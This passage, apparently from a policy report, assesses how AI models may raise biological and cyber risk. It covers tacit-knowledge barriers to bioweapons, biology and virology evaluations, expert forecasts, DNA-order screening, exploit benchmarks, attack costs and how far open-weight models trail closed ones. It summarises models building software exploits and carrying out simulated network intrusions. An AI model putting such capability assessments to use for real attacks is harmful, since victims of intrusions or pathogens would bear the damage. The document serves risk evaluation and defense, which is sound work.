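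The book *Barriers to Bioweapons* covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African bioweapons programs and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. According to *Book review: Barriers to Bioweapons*, it attributes most failures to organizations neither keeping their tacit knowledge nor sharing it effectively. Secrecy made this worse by limiting who could learn from whom. Scholars who discussed the book in ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3* agreed that the research was outstanding and singled out the interviews.

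Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks knowledge is the greatest barrier, but she means knowledge that people gain through experience and pass on by working together. "Physical work, not information" is therefore a loose summary of her position. A model cannot practice on someone's behalf, though it may be able to give some of the advice that a colleague would. She doubts that such advice is enough. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarized, she argued that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

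Her cases are few, and all of them predate modern AI. Her point about secrecy, made in 2012, also matters for open weights, because a group that runs a model on its own machines can ask it anything without an outsider finding out. If models can replace part of what scientists learn from each other, open models would help secret programs most with what she thinks is their biggest problem.

### Models as coaches

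Zhang and colleagues ran a trial that found large gains for novices on computer-based biology tasks. They argue that the need for expertise used to be a natural barrier to dangerous experiments, and that people can now get much of that expertise from a general-purpose model. On this view, a model can shorten the time it takes to learn by writing instructions suited to a beginner and working out why an experiment failed.

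AISI has tested the first two abilities. An expert needs several hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol, while a model takes seconds and can adjust the protocol to the reader's level. AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked.

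To test troubleshooting, AISI wrote open-ended questions about common experimental problems. Human experts scored 44 percent on the biology questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could. The best model scored a little over 80 percent.

AISI also tested whether models could interpret photographs of equipment and experiments, since a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong. Experts scored between 42 and 64 percent on three sets of these questions. Models did far worse until mid-2025, when some overtook the experts.

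These results weaken the idea that only people can give practical advice, but they are less informative about whether a novice can act on it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with mid-2025 models finished the laboratory work no more often than novices without them. AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives. Other models graded the troubleshooting answers, and AISI is still working on how to check such grading.

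### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test of practical skill is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped write its 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. Several leading models did better than most of the human experts.

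Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on the test's questions in their own specialties, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI. The test's developers tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online, and many of the questions draw on tacit knowledge.

Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about real danger than two others that developers often use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and LAB-Bench. The first resembles a science quiz. The second includes ProtocolQA, the error-finding test that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. ProtocolQA's designers put the errors into published protocols themselves, so it is unclear how closely the errors resemble real ones, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

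Even the virology test covers only part of what an attacker would need. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report used only the 107 text questions from a 279-question version, omitting those that require images, so its score is not comparable with a score on the whole test. Beam's developers added a newer test about laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts had selected as potential weapons, but it is also a test of knowledge.

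### What written tests leave out

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests that eight AI companies had described by June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly approached the maximum score on most of the public question sets.

A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help much. A high score is hard to interpret. Ho and Berg identify two physical obstacles that the tests barely touch:

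- **Hands-on skill.** Some tacit knowledge is in the hands, and a multiple-choice question cannot measure it.
- **Infrastructure.** Well-equipped virology laboratories are expensive to set up and run, and difficult to acquire without anyone noticing.

Hands-on skill and laboratory access are both obstacles to a biological attack, but neither seems decisive. Virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other barriers, and a written test can cover tacit knowledge that does not depend on manual skill. Many people already have access to a laboratory.

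A written test also leaves out part of the work of an experiment. Whoever writes the question has already noticed that something went wrong and picked out the relevant details, which a novice in the lab would have to do before asking for help. AISI's photograph questions come closer to that situation, although someone has still chosen the photograph for the test.

Ho and Berg also complained that outsiders could not interpret many of the companies' private tests. In one trial, Anthropic said a fivefold improvement would indicate significant added risk, but people with only the internet had scored 25 percent. Five times that would be 125 percent, and Anthropic did not explain what range of scores was possible. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological risk tests. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release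 open-weight models, for which a mistake about risk would be hardest to correct.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They wanted more trials in real laboratories, perhaps every six months because a trial of each new model would cost too much. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* also says that such trials would be the strongest evidence, but argues that written tests are still useful as weaker evidence.

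### When every step is necessary

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the point that access to biological knowledge is only one part of a chain. Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. If a project has n steps, all of them necessary, and the chance of getting through each one does not depend on the others, then

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing one step. Suppose that a project has four steps. A novice has a 50 percent chance at each of three steps and a 2 percent chance at the fourth. The overall chance is 0.25 percent. A model that made the three easier steps certain would raise it to 2 percent, and no amount of further help with those steps could raise it any more.

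Now suppose that something else, such as better equipment, raises the chance of success at the hardest step to 20 percent. Without the model, the novice would succeed 2.5 percent of the time, and with it 20 percent. The model multiplies the chance of success by eight in both cases, but it adds 1.75 percentage points in the first and 17.5 in the second. A published model that does little harm today could therefore do much more if another obstacle becomes easier to overcome.

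The formula probably exaggerates how separate the steps are. A model that is good at troubleshooting may help with several at once. People can also try again after a failure. Someone with a 20 percent chance at each attempt has a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A model that only saves time could therefore still raise the overall chance of success by allowing more attempts.

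No one has published reliable values for these probabilities. Estimates of how much the laboratory bottleneck matters therefore come mostly from asking people.

### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

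| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protected models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Taken at face value, the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent amounts to at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' results were similar.

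Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The institute thought models had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent now, because experts who expected a model to pass the test in the 2030s may have pictured a system that was also much better at everything else. The institute's next survey provides some evidence of this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak after o3 had passed the test, and the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. However, the survey used a different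 panel and a slightly broader definition, which also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage.

This second survey was mainly about Hong and colleagues' trial, which most respondents had expected to show a large benefit from AI. When they learned that it had not shown one, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 percent.

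Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. In that case, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3 percent. The forecasters evidently believed that laboratory skill is one barrier among several, so the risk would grow by a smaller factor than the novices' success rate. They did not expect such large gains soon, predicting that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030.

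All these figures are opinions about a very rare event. In the second survey, the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. All these figures are better evidence of which obstacles informed people think matter than of the actual risk.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has published more about its biology tests than most developers, and it has become more worried about what its models can do. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with that training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level of capability it calls CB-1.

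The higher level, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic thinks that rare expert talent is the limiting factor there, and sets the threshold at a model that can functionally replace that talent. In June, it described its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that a copy without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Fable and Mythos 5.2", Anthropic found in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it either. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

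Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Anthropic both regard expertise as the main obstacle to an advanced program. Anthropic's higher threshold in effect tests whether a model has removed that obstacle, which is difficult to measure. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on evaluations that people had to run, which are slow to repeat for each new model.

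Anthropic manages the risk by controlling access. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because dangerous work can look like ordinary research and partly because it feared helping state weapons programs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but biomedical researchers have to apply for Mythos. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would give everyone the equivalent of Mythos.

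### Screening DNA orders

Defenders create some of the obstacles to an attack. For example, researchers often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. This check happens outside the model, so it works the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or none.

In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace nucleic acid screening to the mid-2000s, when private organizations developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily. The White House announced in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screened.

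On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems, whereas the old framework largely let suppliers vouch for themselves. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to block jobs that an approved screening system has not authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

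The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it applies only to recipients of federal money for life sciences research. Companies that screen everyone still have to compete with any that avoid the expense. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to cover the whole market, and bipartisan bills in both chambers would widen coverage. Major American suppliers have endorsed such legislation, as have the researchers and former officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June.

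Other governments are also pursuing nucleic acid synthesis screening. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has included it in a biotechnology bill. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad if foreign suppliers had to follow them to sell in the United States.

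A developer that publishes weights now can therefore count on only part of this defense. The experts' estimate of 0.4 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey assumed that major economies legally required screening of orders and customers. It also assumed that developers protected frontier models against jailbreaks and kept the weights closed. An open release has neither of these last two safeguards, so preventing an attack depends more on screening.

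Screening is fairly easy to measure, unlike hands-on skill. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also proposes that legitimate researchers should be able to get DNA cheaply and easily. A developer that ties release to defenders' readiness could use these targets as milestones, and NIST's planned tests should show how close American suppliers are to the 90 percent target.

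## How often AI models can build working exploits

An attack on software needs no laboratory, so researchers can let a model attempt most of it and count how often it succeeds. By July 2026, the strongest American models could build complete exploits for about half of the browser flaws in one widely used test, while the leading open-weight models could build none. But the test covers only part of an attack and involves no defender.

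### Four stages of an attack

To break into a company through a software flaw, an attacker first has to find one. The attacker then confirms that the flaw is real, usually by producing an input that crashes the program, and builds an exploit, which turns the flaw into control over the program. The last stage is the intrusion, in which the attacker uses that control to move through the company's network and steal or damage something. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, and some flaws that crash a program can't be exploited.

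Published tests cover different stages of an attack. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can confirm a flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) test whether models can build an exploit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for short tasks that cover separate skills and for an intrusion into a simulated network.

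| Test | Stage | What the model starts with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Confirming | The program's code and a description of a known flaw | An input that crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one |
| ExploitBench | Confirming and exploiting | The code, a description of the flaw and the official fix | Up to 16 separate milestones |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting | The code and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorized code to read a secret |
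| AISI's narrow tasks | Skills from several stages | One self-contained task | Completing the task |
| AISI's simulated network | Intrusion | Access to the network | The number of steps completed, out of 32 |

In the main versions of CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, researchers tell the model which flaw to work on. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw.

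### From crashes to new flaws

CyberGym contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best result in 2025, scoring 22 percent on a sample of 300 flaws. Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have since tested their own models on it.

Models sometimes also crashed the fixed version of a program, which meant they had triggered a flaw other than the intended one. Wang, Shi and their team collected 759 inputs that did this. Only 35 still crashed the latest version of the software. The researchers examined these by hand, removed duplicates, and found nine previously unknown flaws.

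Most of the 759 crashes came from real flaws, but CyberGym uses old versions of programs, and maintainers had presumably fixed many of the other flaws since. A developer that measured its model's ability to find new flaws by the 759 crashes would overstate that ability more than eightyfold.

The researchers also let two models search the latest versions of 431 projects without telling them what to look for. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which yielded 22 new flaws, and the older GPT-4.1 caused 16, which yielded seven. The drop from crashes to new flaws was much smaller here because the software was current. People still had to check every crash, and nobody tested whether the new flaws were exploitable.

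### How ExploitBench scores a model

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome and several other browsers. All date from 2024 or later. V8 is hard to exploit because its developers have added many layers of protection, which Lee and Brumley left switched on.

The model receives the official fix, which shows where the flaw is. The test therefore resembles an attack on people who haven't installed an update yet. A model gets 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. It can earn 16 capability flags, which fall into five groups:

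1. Reaching the faulty code (two flags).
2. Triggering the flaw, for example by causing a crash (three flags).
3. Gaining limited control inside the sandbox, a barrier that is meant to contain the damage (four flags).
4. Getting past the sandbox to the rest of the program's memory (five flags).
5. Taking over the program, ending with running code of the attacker's choice (two flags).

Only the last flag marks a complete exploit. A program checks all the flags automatically, so the results don't depend on another model's judgment.

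In Lee and Brumley's own tests, published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, completed exploits for 18 of the 41 flaws. Eight publicly available models completed none under the same conditions, although each reached the faulty code for at least 38 flaws. GPT-5.5 completed one when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's coding tool.

These counts use the best of each model's three runs. That is appropriate for modeling an attacker who can practice on a private copy of the browser, but it overstates how often a single run succeeds.

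### Why a share of flags is not a success rate

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 used its own version of ExploitBench, which measures the percentage of available flags that a model captures across all 41 flaws. Later that month, CAISI tested Kimi K3 with AISI and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact percentages from that assessment's charts.

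| Model | Share of flags, first report | Share of flags, Kimi K3 report | Complete exploits, Kimi K3 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 24.4% | 0 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | – | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | – | – |
| Leading American models, on average (closed) | – | 76.2% | 20 of 41 |

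The testers switched off the closed models' outer safety filters, so the scores reflect ability rather than refusals. CAISI's first report has no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another leading open model. GLM-5.2's two scores differ by three points, so small gaps between models in different reports don't mean much.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent without completing any exploits, because models also earn flags for partial progress. Five of the 16 flags require only triggering the flaw. If all 16 apply to every flaw, a model that crashed V8 every time and got no further would score 31 percent, and one that earned every flag except the last would score 94 percent, both without completing an exploit. The leading American models captured 76 percent of the flags but completed exploits for only 49 percent of the flaws.

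The share of flags is still useful as an early warning. Of two models that have built no complete exploits, one can be much closer to building its first, and the flags show which. A skilled attacker may also be able to finish a model's partial work. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should look at both the number of complete exploits and the furthest stage the model reached on each flaw.

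Even a complete exploit in this test is not yet an attack. Lee and Brumley did not test whether a model could avoid security software, keep its access, or make the exploit work on a machine whose exact browser version it didn't know. They warn against reading the scores as a rate of real attacks.

### Three exploit rates for one model

ExploitGym counts only complete exploits, but its results also depend on what researchers include in the test. It covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). In the main test, models had two hours for each flaw, with standard protections switched off.

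Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17 percent. It also broke into 69 other targets through a flaw it had not been told about, for a total of 25 percent. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the higher figure is more relevant to misuse. But when the researchers repeated the 157 successes with the standard protections on, only 45 still worked, or 5 percent of all the flaws.

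GPT-5.5's successes fell in the same way, from 120 to 21. GLM-5.1, the only open model in the study, exploited four flaws with the protections off and none with them on.

The 5 percent figure comes from the test conditions closest to those on a well-maintained machine. It may be too low for a patient attacker, because when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still completing new exploits after the first two. All these percentages also understate success on exploitable flaws, because an unknown number of the 898 flaws cannot be exploited.

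### AISI's short tasks and simulated network

AISI's comparison of open and closed models uses 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, analyzing programs without their source code, and cryptography. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Models get five attempts at each task.

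At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the older Opus 4.5. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

The simulated network, called The Last Ones, tests whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. It contains about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times.

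This network has no security staff or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also made sure there was a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access.

Kimi K3 completed that attack even though it couldn't finish any exploits against V8. A poor score on a heavily protected browser is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, since many organizations are much easier to attack. Success on an undefended network is also weak evidence that a model could break into a bank with a security team watching for intruders.

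### What an attack costs

AISI also compared what the models cost to run. For single tasks, it compared costs only on those that both models in a pair solved every time.

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One run on the simulated network (100 million tokens) | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

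These are estimates from the developers' advertised prices. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware would pay a different amount.

Cost can matter more than the top score when an attacker has many possible targets and doesn't mind which of them falls. If the attempts have similar chances of success, then

expected successes = budget × success rate ÷ cost per attempt

A model that succeeds a fifth as often as another but costs a tenth as much per attempt produces twice as many successful attacks for the same money. Retrying also raises the chance of success, as long as it doesn't alert anybody. If Kimi K3 had an independent one-in-ten chance each time it attacked the simulated network, ten attempts would give it a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

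A model that is cheap to run can still be expensive per exploit if it almost never succeeds. In ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 cost an average of $6.39 per flaw attempted and GPT-5.5 cost $34.55. Dividing each model's total cost by its number of successes gives about $1,430 per exploit for GLM-5.1 and $260 for GPT-5.5. Cheap open models therefore look most useful against large numbers of easy targets, and the strongest models against hard ones.

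Using AI to exploit hard targets is already cheap by human standards. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run on ExploitBench. It had three runs at each of 41 flaws and produced 18 complete exploits, so each exploited flaw cost roughly $1,400. By comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

The software around a model affects the cost too. GPT-5.5 cost $51 per run in Lee and Brumley's standard setup and $10 in OpenAI's own tool, where it got slightly further.

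Falling prices don't by themselves favor attackers, because defenders can use the same cheap models. However, defenders usually have more to search and check.

### Tests that score both sides

A few tests measure attack and defense on the same flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which organizations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. The researchers tested eight agents, each a model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each agent had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw without being told where to look, exploiting a flaw that the researchers described, and patching one. A patch counted if it stopped the researchers' exploit and the system still passed its tests.

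| Agent | Find | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with OpenAI's coding tool | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 with a basic tool | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's coding tool | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a basic tool | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) with a basic tool | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

With OpenAI's tool, o3 patched almost twice as many flaws as it exploited, but with the basic tool it patched slightly fewer than it exploited. This is probably because coding tools make it easier to edit files, which patching requires and exploiting often doesn't. For an open model, the balance between patching and exploiting in such a test would therefore depend partly on tools that the developer doesn't control.

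DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested only defense in its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, explains that teams had to build systems that found and patched flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the teams together found 86 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent a year earlier. The average cost was about $152 per successful task.

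ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives the counts behind those percentages. Out of 63 challenges, the systems found 54 flaws and patched 43. The organizers' slides, in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, use a total of 70 planted flaws, which lowers the rates to 77 and 61 percent. The systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for real flaws in Java programs but none for the six in C programs. The competition did not score exploits, so its results can't be used to compare attack and defense.

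*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) measured how much harder defense is when the defender also has to find the flaw. It tested agents on 920 past flaws and capped spending at $10 per flaw. When the agents received an input that triggered the flaw, they patched 83 to 87 percent. When they had to find a flaw first, they found and fixed a flaw in 66 percent of cases with GPT-5.4, 44 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38 percent with Opus 4.6. Without the cap, Opus 4.6 rose to 63 percent, so a defender's budget can matter as much as its choice of model. *CWE-bench* (2026) also requires agents to find flaws before repairing them, and keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private so that future models can't train on them.

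The most direct comparison is *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which gave three agents the same 209 publicly known flaws to attack and to repair.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The first two models did better at attack. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, though that difference could be due to chance.

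Heldt and his team also tested the models on five private pieces of software, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Attack scores were higher than repair scores on three of the five and lower on the other two. Kimi K3 averaged 0.52 out of 1 on attack and 0.13 on repair, and GLM-5.3, a newer open model, also did better at attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did better at repair. Each model's average covers at most ten comparisons, on software that the researchers chose because they knew it well, so these results don't establish that open models in general favor attackers.

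### Whether the ratio of exploits to patches is a better measure

The ratio of exploits to patches reflects the offense–defense balance more closely than the exploit rate alone, because it accounts for defense as well as offense. If a new model exploits twice as many flaws as the old one and also patches twice as many, its exploit rate doubles but the ratio stays the same.

But a model can have a better ratio only because it is worse at attacking. In the test on 209 flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex seems more defensive than GPT-5.5 for this reason, even though it repaired three fewer flaws.

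The patch half of the ratio is also less reliable than the exploit half, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while a patch can pass a test and still be bad. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked patches from 11 agents on 213 flaws. The three best agents passed more than 97 percent of the time when the only check was whether the original crash had stopped, and 75 to 82 percent when the patches were tested against several different crashing inputs. When the researchers also checked that the program still behaved correctly, only about half of the patches passed. If an agent exploits half of a set of flaws and only half of its patches are sound, offense and defense are even, though a 97 percent patch rate would make the agent seem to favor defense by about two to one.

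Heldt and colleagues also found that in 92 of 524 checks, a different exploit worked after the defending agent's repair had blocked the first one. Some of those repairs were unfinished, and many of the checks involved the same software, so the result doesn't show how often finished patches fail.

Totals also don't show whether a model can patch the same flaws it can exploit. Suppose a model can exploit 50 of 100 flaws and patch 50, a ratio of one to one. Defenders using the model can fix every flaw that attackers using it can exploit if the two sets of 50 are the same, but none of those flaws if the sets don't overlap.

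A more useful figure would be the number of flaws a model can exploit but cannot properly repair. In the test on 209 flaws, that number is at least 23 for GPT-5.5 and at least 47 for Opus 4.7, because each model exploited that many more flaws than it repaired. A developer could measure this for its own model before release by checking the patches thoroughly and giving the model the same budget for exploits and repairs.

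Even using that figure would mean assuming that a finished patch protects people. All the flaws in ExploitBench already had official fixes, so a model that was better at writing patches would not have helped. Users' protection against those exploits depends on how quickly the fixes reach their machines.

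## Whether defenders can fix software fast enough

To stay ahead, defenders must find a flaw, write a fix and get it installed in the time between a closed model learning to exploit that kind of flaw and an open-weight model matching it. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to catch up. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, though many of those reports were recent.

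### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months. It compared each open model with the closed model that performed about as well on the same cyber tests. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which gives the four-month figure. On simulated networks it equaled only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

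CAISI ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single score. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, scored about where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research compared models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. According to The Decoder, Lyptus used 291 tasks and put the lag at about 5.7 months.

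The estimates differ partly because they cover different open models and skills. Since January 2026, open models have trailed by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so they seem further behind at building exploits than at most other things.

Closed models also improve unevenly. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. After a jump like that, open models fall further behind closed ones even if their developers keep up their usual pace. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview, because AISI compared the open models with older closed ones.

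Anthropic thinks this has already happened. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. That would make the lag four or five months. Epoch AI's index implies a lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 in August level with the leading models of January or February, and so still behind Mythos Preview. Both could be right, because the index averages many tasks, while Anthropic looked at one ability, which may be all an attacker needs. But Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so Epoch AI's figure is the safer estimate of the overall lag.

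### What a lag leaves out

AISI gave each model the same number of tokens per attempt, but attackers can buy more. In Lyptus Research's tests, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of task it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus Research found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens gave about the same improvement as ten months of progress. Nobody has shown that open models gain as much from a bigger budget. If they do, an attacker could make up for open models' entire lag by running a cheap one for longer.

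The lag is also useful only to defenders who have the closed model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. A hospital outside the program had the same time to prepare but could not use the model to search its own software for vulnerabilities.

Some outsiders may not have to wait for an open model. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the program.

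### From a published fix to a working attack

Defenders also face a much shorter deadline once they publish a fix. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, which often reveals the flaw. Attackers can then use the flaw during the patch gap, the time before the fix reaches users' machines.

Skilled people used to need weeks to work out from a fix how to exploit the flaw it repaired. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. By then, most users who updated promptly were safe.

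The same Anthropic study measured the patch gap for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web programs. The median time between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release to users was 19 days. That is fast for the industry, but it doesn't include the time users take to restart their browsers. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour and exploits for eight of the 18 flaws in about 12 hours. The researchers tested that component on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defenses.

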